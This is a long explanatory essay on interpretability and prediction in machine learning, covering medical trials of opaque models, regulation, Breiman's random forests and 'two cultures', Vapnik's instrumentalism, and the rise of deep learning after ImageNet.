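A randomised trial can supply the missing number. Researchers assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. If survival differs between the groups by more than chance can explain, the treatment caused the difference. A held-out test set shows only how well a model's predictions match past records, and those records reflect the effects of whatever treatment the patients received.

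Cooper and colleagues pointed out that randomly sending pneumonia patients home would have been unethical, because some of them would have needed a hospital. They proposed randomising the doctors instead, giving only some of them access to a model's predictions, and then comparing how the patients fared and how many stayed at home. Such trials are feasible, and Cooper and colleagues cite one with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

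A trial of the network might still have missed the danger to asthma patients. Suppose doctors use the network in one of two groups, each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have asthma, and the doctors with the network send all 50 home. With the death rates invented earlier, about 10 of these 50 patients would die, compared with 2 or 3 in the other group. About 95 patients without asthma would also die in each group, bringing the totals to roughly 105 and 98. Chance alone commonly produces a difference of 13 deaths between groups of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm from the totals, the researchers would need about 25,000 patients in each group. They would have a fair chance of finding it in the small trial if they compared the asthma patients separately, but they would need a reason to make that comparison, such as the one the readable rule provided.

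Aspirin shows the same weakness. Researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, only around 1980, after some eighty years of use. But they found the link by comparing sick and healthy children, and knowing how aspirin worked had not revealed it. It is therefore better to both read a model and test it than to substitute one for the other.

LeCun's comparison with drugs is also weakened because a network's accuracy can change with the equipment, while aspirin has the same chemistry in every hospital. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's illness. A trial at one hospital may be a poor guide to a network's accuracy at another, or at the same hospital after it buys new scanners.

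The comparison does justify using opaque models that have been tested in good trials, and some have. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or to screening in which a deep learning system helped radiologists read the mammograms. In results published in 2025, radiologists using the system found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial established this without anyone having to explain the network's weights. Most opaque medical models have not been tested this way.

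### What regulators require

Regulators mostly accept opaque medical models if the makers provide evidence that the models perform well. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked makers of AI devices to describe the model and its data, report how well it performs, including for relevant groups of patients, and inform users clearly. It did not ask them to explain how the trained model computes its answers. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are similar enough to a device already on the market, and this kind of clearance usually does not require a randomised trial.

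US law does give some readable software an advantage. Under a 2016 statute, a program that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it meets certain other conditions. The FDA kept this condition on independent review when it revised its guidance in January 2026. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, even if they are readable.

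The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This requirement did not yet apply to medical devices in 2026, and the Act does not ban opaque models. Neither the FDA nor the EU has adopted Rudin's proposal, so the maker of an opaque device does not have to find out whether a readable model would perform as well.

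## Breiman's case for prediction over explanation

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman defended the principle that regulators apply when they ask for evidence of performance rather than an explanation. He thought his fellow statisticians had become too attached to models that were easy to interpret but often wrong.

### Two cultures of statistics

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that takes in inputs, such as a patient's test results, and produces a response, such as whether the patient survives. Statisticians want to predict future responses and to learn how nature connects the responses to the inputs.

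Members of what Breiman called the data modeling culture assume a form for the process that turns inputs into responses. In linear regression, for example, the response is assumed to be a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights from the data and interpret them as facts about the world. Members of the algorithmic modeling culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts the response well on a held-out test set. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second. According to Kass (2021), Breiman had noticed in the 1990s that computer scientists largely ignored traditional statistics and often succeeded anyway.

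Breiman had joined the minority during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he had to predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. The spectra varied in length, so the standard methods were hard to apply. Breiman wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that suited a spectrum of any length and had a program arrange them into a decision tree, which was 95% accurate. When he described the method to a friend at Berkeley, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

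Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a data model are about the model, and are true of nature only if the model resembles it. In one of his examples, a study used linear regression to relate university salaries to gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The weight for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had checked whether a linear formula described the salaries.

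Standard statistical tests might not show that a model is wrong. Breiman once simulated data with seven variables and a known amount of curvature, and these tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. He therefore wanted statisticians to judge a model by how well it predicted new cases.

### How a random forest works

Breiman gave decision trees a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials, and overheard one of them say that the judges in "District N", which the tree had singled out, were dragging their feet.

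A random forest predicts better by combining many trees. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, built one as follows:

1. Draw examples at random from the training set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original set. Some examples come up more than once, and about a third do not come up at all.
2. Grow a decision tree on this sample. At each branching point, pick a few variables at random and split the examples on whichever of these separates the classes best.
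3. Repeat the first two steps to grow more trees, typically 100.
4. To classify a new case, run it through every tree and take the most common answer.

Suppose three trees are each wrong on 30% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. The majority vote is wrong only when at least two trees are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. With five such trees, the probability falls to 16.3%. But if all the trees make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time. The random choices in the first two steps make the trees' mistakes differ.

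Breiman proved a limit on the forest's error:

error ≤ *ρ*(1 − *s*²) ÷ *s*²

Here *s* is the strength of the trees, meaning the average margin by which votes for the right class exceed votes for the leading wrong one, and *ρ* measures how strongly the trees' results are correlated. If there are two classes and the trees are right 80% of the time on average, *s* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the forest's error is at most about 1.78*ρ*. Halving the correlation halves this limit. Breiman thought the limit was probably loose, but it shows that a good forest needs strong trees whose results are weakly correlated. On one artificial problem with ten classes and 1,000 inputs that looked uninformative, the individual trees were wrong 60% of the time and the forest was wrong 2.8% of the time.

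On real data, Breiman compared forests with single trees. These are some of the error rates on test data:

| Task | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The forest cut the error by at least half on three of these tasks but barely reduced it on the diabetes task. Single trees are also a fairly weak baseline. On the digits, a neural network designed for the task had an error rate of 5.1%. Caruana's readable additive models later did slightly better than random forests on hospital data.

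Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He concluded that accuracy generally requires complex methods, and that it is soundest to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

### Many models that fit equally well

Breiman's deeper argument was that a readable model may not deserve to be read as the truth. If a statistician has 30 variables and wants a linear formula that uses five of them, the number of possible choices is

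(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 142,506

Many of these formulas usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, yet they can differ considerably in which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same events. It affects opaque models too. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, from different starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

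Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal in every record. Then *y* = 2*x*₁, *y* = 2*x*₂ and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ make identical predictions, and no test on such records can distinguish them. But if someone raises *x*₁ by one and leaves *x*₂ alone, the first formula predicts that *y* will rise by two, the second that it will not change, and the third that it will rise by one. A statistician who has only these records and publishes the first formula as an account of what causes *y* is therefore guessing.

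This is a strong objection to trusting a model just because it is simple and fits the data. But it does not support opaque models, because a random forest trained on the same records cannot settle the question either.

Breiman replied that people can get reliable information from a random forest without understanding how it makes its predictions. His main example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression on all 19 variables lowered this to 17.4%, and a random forest lowered it to 12.3%. To find out which variables mattered, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the forest's error increased. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and either could replace the other. Judging by the weights in the logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 had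 seemed most important, but a logistic regression on those two alone did worse than predicting that everyone survives.

With so few patients, the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% amounts to about eight people. Breiman also found that logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than with all 19 variables. So the opaque model had helped him find a readable model that was simpler and more accurate than the one he started with. That supports the claim that opaque models can be informative, but it also suggests that the original logistic regression was a poor example of what readable models can do.

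The example also shows that Breiman was less of an instrumentalist than his reputation suggests. He wanted to learn about nature's mechanism, and thought that an accurate opaque model was often a better source of information about it than an inaccurate readable one. Rudin later used the Rashomon effect to argue instead that an accurate readable model often exists, because a large collection of equally good models is likely to include some that people can read.

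### Replies from other statisticians

The journal printed Breiman's paper with comments from four other statisticians. One of them, David Cox of Oxford, had invented one of the standard models that Breiman criticized. Cox thought the paper caricatured mainstream statistics, but with enough truth to be thought-provoking. He reluctantly accepted that a black box may be best for predictions in conditions like those in the data, such as short-term flood forecasts.

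But Cox pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions quite different from those that produced the data. In 2001, for example, British officials wanted to know how the epidemic of vCJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop. Someone might also ask how many cancers Americans would avoid if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. The pneumonia network had the same difficulty with patients a hospital might send home.

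Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and added, "I agree." He also accepted that simple models can be useful when scientists already understand the mechanism or have too little data. But he complained that Cox's examples of problems suited to black boxes were among the least interesting, and he argued that starting from a formal model was no longer realistic for many problems in genetics and astronomy. By this point the two disagreed mostly about which kind of problem was more common and more important.

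Bradley Efron of Stanford objected more to the paper's general attitude. "The whole point of science is to open up black boxes," he wrote. He agreed that a post office needs only correct readings of handwritten addresses, but noted that the doctor who had studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease. Efron was also wary of the paper's comparisons between methods. He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the older method, and that complicated methods are harder to criticise.

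Breiman answered that science moves from simple models to complex ones. Physicists accept general relativity and quantum mechanics, although both are harder to understand than Newton's laws. The comparison is weak. Physicists know what the terms in their equations stand for and can use them to make predictions far outside the conditions of earlier experiments, but nobody can do this with the 100 trees of a random forest.

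Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, agreed with Breiman about judging models on test data but disputed that accuracy required giving up readability. The company's clients insisted on models they could understand, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them. On one dataset, a scorecard that added up 162 weights slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000. Hoadley also doubted whether anyone could measure a variable's importance from a black box, since another model might do equally well without that variable. This objection applies the Rashomon effect to Breiman's own method, and Breiman admitted that "importance" had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

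On readability, Breiman called Fair, Isaac an exception. He described a computer scientist who managed money with large neural networks and showed clients simple decision trees fitted to the networks' outputs. "Keeps them happy!" the computer scientist explained. The trees were post-hoc explanations, like those from Trepan, and here they mainly served to reassure clients. Breiman concluded that interpretability in such fields was a secondary goal "that can be finessed".

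### Vapnik's defence of instrumentalism

Vladimir Vapnik explicitly defended instrumentalism and gave it a mathematical basis. He developed his theory at a Soviet research institute in the 1960s and 1970s and later worked at Bell Laboratories. As Jones recounts, Vapnik wrote in 2006 that the older approach to learning from data was realist, because its users aimed to recover the law that had produced the data. He sought only a function that predicted well, and he thought this instrumentalism had played a crucial role in the success of pattern recognition.

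The argument is that predicting is an easier problem than finding the truth. Suppose a program only has to predict whether each patient will live or die. The best prediction is death whether the risk of dying is 51% or 99%, so the program can make the best possible predictions even if it misestimates every patient's risk.

In *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vapnik contrasts methods that estimate the function itself with his theory, which estimates only the risk, the error to expect from a function. Estimating the function suffers from the "curse of dimensionality". If each variable has ten possible values, two variables have 100 combinations, but twenty have 10²⁰, too many for any dataset to cover.

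Vapnik's best-known method, the support vector machine, avoids this problem. If a flat boundary can separate two classes of examples, the program chooses the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest ones, which are called support vectors. Removing any other example leaves the boundary where it was. So if researchers hold back one example, retrain the program and test it on that example, it can make a mistake only if the example was a support vector. For *N* training examples, this leads to a guarantee:

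expected error ≤ expected number of support vectors ÷ (*N* − 1)

With 1,001 examples and an average of 50 support vectors, the expected error is at most 5%. The formula does not include the number of variables, so researchers can add thousands of combinations of the original variables to make the classes easier to separate, as long as the number of support vectors stays small. A support vector machine using this approach had an error rate of 4.1% on the handwritten digits, lower than the rates for Breiman's forest and the neural network.

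Cherkassky argues in *Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity* that instrumentalism follows directly from Vapnik's theory. He says realism is not possible because finite data cannot reveal the true model, though they can be enough to find one that predicts well.

That conclusion goes too far. Vapnik's guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, which is not true of Cox's question about X-rays. Scientists can also collect new data. In the earlier example with *x*₁ and *x*₂, an experimenter could change one variable, hold the other fixed and rule out at least two of the three formulas. A post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics questions the assumption that the only choice is between a single true model and extreme instrumentalism. Vapnik's theory gives good grounds for ignoring the mechanism when a system will operate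 in the conditions it was trained in, but not for giving up on mechanisms in general.

### Did ensembles make neural networks respectable?

A random forest is one kind of ensemble, a predictor that combines other predictors. In a 1996 report, Breiman and Nong Shang called such a predictor "almost inscrutable" but said it could be quite accurate. A famous ensemble of many different predictors won the Netflix Prize in 2009.

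Jones argues that such successes changed what people would accept. A generation earlier, neural networks had been "deeply problematic" because they were inscrutable. He says their revival from about 2012 "rests squarely on the legitimation of such ensemble models". Jones cites no evidence that the acceptance of ensembles led to the revival of neural networks, though the order of events fits, and a company already using an inscrutable ensemble would plausibly object less to an inscrutable network.

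Breiman was the leading advocate of ensembles, but he accepted neural networks first. He went to the main neural network conference in 1992 as a sceptic and came back "a believer", because the networks predicted better in tests than anything he had seen. His paper on bagging, an early ensemble method, appeared four years later.

Researchers' reasons for leaving neural networks also count against the thesis. They moved to support vector machines, which scored better but which Breiman also classed as black boxes. So opacity was probably not what had kept them away from neural networks, and they did not need ensembles to make it acceptable. They returned after 2012, once neural networks had the best scores again.

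Jones's thesis is more plausible for people outside machine learning research, such as Hoadley's clients, who still demanded readable scores in 2001. It would gain support if such businesses had first rejected neural networks as opaque, then adopted ensembles, and only later accepted neural networks. Even then, the Netflix Prize would be a poor precedent for medicine or credit, because a bad film recommendation does little harm.

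### Prediction and inference across the sciences

Breiman wanted statisticians to use a wider range of tools. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, examined whether scientists in general have moved towards his second culture. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published between 1990 and 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. They labelled each technique by its purpose, classing linear and logistic regression as inference, which aims to understand a phenomenon, and neural networks and ensembles as prediction.

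The two kinds of regression have made up a shrinking share of these papers since 2016, while deep learning has grown quickly in every broad area of science. Méndez Isla and colleagues describe two waves. From 2015 to 2021, scientists mostly adopted networks that they trained on their own data and could describe in a paper. Since 2022, the fastest growth has been in large language models such as ChatGPT. A scientist who uses one of these commercial models controls the prompt but not the training data, weights or updates, and may be unable to say even how the model was built.

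Deep learning has clearly grown, but the evidence that it has displaced inference is weaker. Logistic regression is the most common technique over the whole period, appearing in 11% of the papers. A technique's share can also shrink while the number of papers using it grows, because the total number of machine learning papers has risen so fast. And researchers may not mention a routine regression in an abstract, whereas they have good reason to mention a new neural network.

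The study also reports that regression is growing more slowly than research as a whole in health and the social sciences. Its measure cannot establish this, because it compares the growth of a technique's *share* of machine learning papers with the growth in the *number* of all papers in the area. Suppose that in one year machine learning papers increase by 20%, all medical papers by 5%, and medical papers that mention logistic regression by 10%. Papers that mention logistic regression would be growing twice as fast as medical papers overall, but their share of machine learning papers would fall by about 8%, so the technique would score below average. The results for the social sciences are also mixed, with one comparison finding a pronounced decline in regression and another finding that its share was stable or slightly higher after 2015.

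A more basic problem is that a technique does not show what a scientist used it for. The Pittsburgh group used logistic regression to predict pneumonia deaths, but the study would count that as inference. Breiman used a random forest to find out which variables mattered in hepatitis, but the study would count that as prediction.

In Ratti's account, scientists control a method to the extent that they can establish whether it meets their field's standards and trace how it produced its result. They may lose some of this control when they switch techniques. Psychiatrists, for example, can help choose the features that a program extracts from brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex, and then check whether those features make sense. If a neural network constructs its own features, psychiatrists may not be able to tell what it has measured. Ratti is not pessimistic about scientists' control,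 but warns that adopting machine learning commits them to methodological choices that can subtly change the aims of their science.

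## ImageNet and the return of neural networks

From the mid-1990s, most machine learning researchers lost interest in neural networks, and many took up support vector machines. Both kinds of model were hard to interpret, but researchers knew much more about how support vector machines train. Yann LeCun, who built neural networks at Bell Laboratories to read handwriting, has long argued that researchers abandoned working networks because there was no theory of them. Neural networks became popular again after the 2012 ImageNet contest, although researchers still had no such theory.

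### Convex and non-convex error surfaces

A model's error can be thought of as the height of a landscape in which each position is one choice of weights. Gradient descent moves downhill. The landscape is convex, like a bowl, if a straight line between any two points on it never passes below its surface.

For the model output = *w* × *x* and the earlier training example, in which the input 2 has the answer 3, the error is (3 − 2*w*)². Plotted against *w*, the error forms a bowl-shaped curve with its lowest point at *w* = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step covers 40% of the remaining distance to that point, whether *w* starts at 0 or at −10. A convex error surface, such as this curve, is level only where the error is lowest, so training cannot settle on a worse answer.

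The two-weight network, *v* × max(0, *u* × *x*), has a different error surface. The error is zero when *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 3, and also when *u* = 3 and *v* = 0.5. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 1.75, the output is 6.125 and the error is about 9.8. The surface there is far above the straight line joining the two zero-error points, so it is non-convex.

Training can also get stuck. With *u* = −0.5 and *v* = 1, the network outputs 0 and the error is 9, but a slight change to either weight leaves the output at 0. The error's slope with respect to each weight is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. Restarting with a positive *u* solves the problem here, but for a large network, nobody could predict how often training would end badly.

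Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so two researchers who use the same data and settings get the same boundary. Vapnik had also proved a limit on its expected error. In Lipton's terms, the method had algorithmic transparency, even if nobody could follow its decisions.

Finding the lowest error a model can reach doesn't help much if that error is still high. A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or however long it trains, and a support vector machine also needs suitable inputs. LeCun (2009) described the traditional approach to recognition, in which people designed a program to extract features from the raw input and a general-purpose classifier learned only from those features. He wanted networks to learn the features too.

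### Did researchers leave for lack of theory?

LeCun wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the field had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because they lacked guarantees. He told Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that networks had become "the topic of mockery". In 2007 the organisers of NeurIPS turned down a workshop on them, so LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio held a "pirate workshop", which hundreds of people attended. The three had started to use the term "deep learning" partly because the name "neural networks" put people off.

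Some evidence supports LeCun's claim that the networks had performed well. Banks were using his group's networks to read cheques by the mid-1990s. In a comparison LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, their convolutional network and the best support vector machine each misread about 0.8% of the MNIST digits. On the digits that Breiman used, the support vector machine had been more accurate, so researchers who switched to it did not lose accuracy, at least on problems of that size.

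The rival explanation is that networks were slow and hard to train. In the 1980s, for example, LeCun and a student had to write their own software from scratch. Hinton, LeCun's postdoctoral supervisor, thought LeCun was doing nothing because he was always programming.

Networks with many layers were also hard to train because the error signal could shrink as it passed back through them. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope of the unit's response curve. Many networks used an S-shaped curve called tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 1.5 its slope is about 0.18, so five such layers, ignoring the weights, reduce the signal to 0.18⁵, or about 0.0002, of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn.

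Data was scarce as well. In July 2009 LeCun warned in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* that supervised convolutional networks "don't work with few labeled samples". He and his allies thought the remedy was to train each layer on unlabelled data first and use backpropagation only for fine-tuning. He told Mitchell that this proved unnecessary if people used a different response curve, normalised the signals properly and applied a few other tricks. So for several years even the strongest advocates of deep networks did not know the best way to train them.

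LeCun's own break from the subject, between 1996 and 2002, had more to do with business. When AT&T split up, his team lost the engineers who turned its research into cheque readers. The patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where, according to LeCun, nobody knew what one was, and he opened champagne when the patents expired in 2007.

The timing favours the practical explanation. Vision researchers returned to neural networks within about two years of the 2012 contest, although nobody had proved that training would converge. If the missing proof had been the main obstacle, it should still have kept them away. LeCun could answer that researchers did prefer provable methods, and that only an enormous lead could overcome that preference. His experience shortly before the contest gives that answer some support.

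### The letter to CVPR

In 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper to the 2012 CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, describing a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. LeCun recalls that the network's results were state of the art and that it ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival.

All three reviews were very negative. LeCun withdrew the paper and wrote to the programme chair, Serge Belongie, that machine learning researchers had no reason to submit to CVPR when nobody there could understand their work. The letter soon circulated online. ICML, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper.

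This is a good example of a norm at work, because reviewers turned down a paper with a leading score. By LeCun's account, they asked why a network should learn features that people could design, and they doubted that a method they had never heard of could work so well. They did not ask for a proof of convergence, so their objection was closer to distrust of an unfamiliar method than to a demand for theory. This is only LeCun's side of the story, and reviewers have reason to be suspicious of a surprisingly good result that they cannot follow.

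### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled images. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories that included many breeds of dog. A program could name five categories for each test image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which the right category was not among the five. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered the network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that it has 60 million parameters. The network has five convolutional layers, followed by layers in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, and it outputs a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

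In a convolutional layer, according to the team's slides, every unit applies the same small filter to a different part of the input. Suppose a row of pixels has the brightness values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The results are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the 1 marks the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves, the 1 moves with it, so the network does not have to learn to detect edges separately at each position.

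This greatly reduces the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. A single unit connected to the whole 224 × 224 pixel image would need about 150,000.

The team replaced the S-shaped curve with the same cut-off at zero as in the two-weight network. Its slope is 1 whenever a unit is on, so it does not shrink the error signal. In a test, a smaller network with this cut-off reached the same training error six times faster than one with tanh, an S-shaped curve. To discourage the network from memorising the images, the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies. For the same reason, they switched off a random half of the units in two of the large final layers at each training step. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The team lowered the learning rate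 by hand whenever the error stopped improving.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Best entry of 2011 | 25.8% |
| Runner-up in 2012 | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet (on validation images) | 18.2% |
| Average of five | 16.4% |
| Average of seven (the winning result) | 15.3% |

The winner was an ensemble of seven networks, though one network alone would have won easily. Two of the seven had first trained on the wider ImageNet collection, which is why some accounts give the winning error as 16.4% and others as 15.3%. The best result without a neural network was no better than the best result of the year before.

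The runner-up's method was not really readable either. It measured hand-designed properties of many small patches of an image, such as the directions in which the brightness changed. A very long list of numbers summarised how the patches differed from a typical mixture, and linear classifiers gave each number a weight. People had designed every stage and knew what it measured, but they could not tell from the weights why the program called a picture a leopard. Vision researchers who switched to AlexNet gave up knowing what the features measured and being sure that training would find the best weights, but they had already lost the ability to follow a decision.

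### The lesson about demanding theory first

Krizhevsky presented the result at a workshop in Florence. According to LeCun, the room was packed, Krizhevsky did not explain what a convolutional network was, and for most of the audience it was "a UFO". LeCun says, with some exaggeration, that CVPR would accept no papers that used neural networks in 2012 and only papers that used them in 2014. Dotan and Milli report that by 2014 nearly all the ImageNet entries were deep networks, and Koch and Peterson's publication counts show the same shift beginning in 2013.

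Deep learning also succeeded outside ImageNet. *Deep Learning 2012*, a post on a machine learning blog, lists a win in a Kaggle prediction contest, wide adoption in speech recognition and strong support from industry before discussing images. It calls the year "a significant capability breakout" and says deep learning now seemed undeniably worth investigating for applications with plenty of data. It gives no theoretical reason for this, and few readers would have wanted one at that point.

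LeCun drew the more general lesson that it is "completely wrong methodologically" to favour a method because people can analyse it and to dismiss one that works better because their theory does not cover it. This is hard to fault as advice about what to study, since a researcher in 2005 who worked only on convex methods could not have discovered that deep networks train well with enough data. It is less convincing as advice about what to deploy, because mistakes in deployed systems can hurt people, while a mislabelled image in a contest does not.

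One success is also a weak basis for a rule. People remember AlexNet because it won, while methods that lacked a theory and failed are mostly forgotten. Dotan and Milli add that the results of a contest cannot establish which contest matters. PASCAL VOC, the better-established image challenge, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 categories and nearly 1.5 million images. When ImageNet appeared in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of objects before a program could recognise one well. A field that had kept to small datasets might have continued to prefer support vector machines, perhaps correctly for those datasets.

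Large companies mostly took up neural networks after the ImageNet results. Some had begun using deep networks for speech recognition around 2009, but LeCun dates the wider rush to 2013, when Google hired Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and Facebook hired LeCun. Commercial competition therefore probably accelerated a change in computer vision that the contest had started.

### Improving AlexNet by looking inside it

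Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, of New York University, thought that even a winning network needed an explanation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they wrote that without knowing how and why such networks work, building better ones is "reduced to trial-and-error".

The researchers chose one active unit, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. This produced a picture of the pattern in the image that had activated the unit. Units in the second layer responded to corners and simple textures, and those in higher layers to things like dogs' faces and wheels. The researchers also slid a grey square across the images to check whether the network was using the object or its surroundings. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability the network assigned to the right breed fell sharply.

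The pictures showed two faults in AlexNet. Many first-layer filters detected either very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer contained false patterns because the first layer moved its filters four pixels at a time and skipped too much detail. Zeiler and Fergus cut the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The top-5 error of a single network fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. Zeiler was later among the winners of the 2013 contest.

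Partial understanding came within about a year, and it was useful. The gain was modest compared with AlexNet's ten-point winning margin, and someone trying out filter sizes at random might have found the same change. Most of the later progress on ImageNet came from deeper networks, which their designers found largely by experiment. But Zeiler and Fergus knew what to change before they changed it, and the grey square let them check whether the network was using the part of the image that contained the dog, which could not be determined from a test score.

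### Networks that memorise random labels

The next result showed how little the available theory explained. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the label on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with one of the ten classes chosen at random, so a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck. They then trained standard networks on the images without changing the training settings.

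The networks learned every random label. They classified only about 10% of new images correctly, which is no better than chance, because the labels they had learned had no relation to the images. When trained on the true labels, one of these networks classified about 86% of new images correctly, even without the usual measures against memorising. On ImageNet with random labels, a network learned the labels of 95% of more than a million training images.

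This undermines a standard explanation of why learning works. One way to measure the flexibility of a family of models is to ask how well its best member can match random labels. Suppose ten images get one of two labels by coin toss. A family with a single fixed rule will match about five of them, which counts as a flexibility of 0. A family with a rule for each of the 1,024 possible labellings will always match all ten, which counts as 1. For problems with two classes, the theory then gives a limit:

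error on new cases ≤ error in training + flexibility + a small term that shrinks with more data

If the flexibility is 1, the limit is at least 100%, which is true of any model and so is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues had shown that the networks were about as flexible as possible. The network and the training method were the same in both experiments, yet the error on new images was 14% with true labels and 90% with random ones. A theory that considers only the family of models has to give the same limit for both.

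Theory did not fully explain why convex methods worked, either. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel method exactly to the MNIST training digits, with nothing to stop it memorising, and it still got only about 1.2% of new digits wrong. Convexity explains why training finds a good fit to the examples, but not why that fit carries over to new ones. Researchers who chose support vector machines in the 1990s for their guarantees were relying on a theory that covered less than it seemed to.

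The experiment did less to undermine the practice of judging models by their scores. Memorising showed up at once as poor performance on a held-out test set, and the mathematical case for such tests holds however flexible the model is. Researchers could still use test scores to predict how well a network would do on similar images, but they had lost the leading explanation of why it was reliable and when it would stop being so.

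### A second test set for ImageNet

By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned networks against the same ImageNet images for years, which breaks the rule that models should be fixed before anyone looks at the test data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues measured the effect by collecting 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and testing dozens of existing models on them.

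Every model did worse on the new test, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy on its first guess fell from about 57% to 44%. Recht and colleagues compared the drop to about five years of progress. But the models ranked in nearly the same order as before, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test, the newest models' accuracy should have fallen the most.

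Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, even though people had tried to match them to the old ones. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop in accuracy to a statistical bias in that matching, and estimated that only about 3.6 of the average 11.7 points remained unexplained.

These results fit Hardt's defence of benchmarks, which rests on rankings rather than scores. Accuracy dropped by more than ten points even though the selection of images had changed so subtly that specialists needed a year to work out how. Nobody could have predicted the size of the drop from the old score.

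### What influential papers valued before and after

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 highly cited machine learning papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19, before and after AlexNet. Besides performance, 88% of the papers presented building on past work as a merit, 85% quantitative evidence and 84% efficiency. Of the papers that presented efficiency as a merit, only 15% also presented needing few resources as one, and many treated efficiency as a way to train on more data. Some 68% of all the papers did not mention any societal need, and 98% did not mention possible harm.

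These percentages combine the two periods, so they cannot show whether 2012 made a difference. The only evidence on that is a rough estimate, which Birhane and colleagues advise treating with caution. They trained simple word-based classifiers on their own annotations and ran them on NeurIPS papers going back to 1987. By this estimate, claims about performance, accuracy and beating the state of the art became gradually more common over the whole period, which fits the slow spread of benchmarks better than a sudden change in 2012.

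Authorship and funding did change clearly. The share of papers with ties to companies, through authors or funding, rose from 45% to 79%, and the share with ties to the largest technology companies rose from 21% to 66%.

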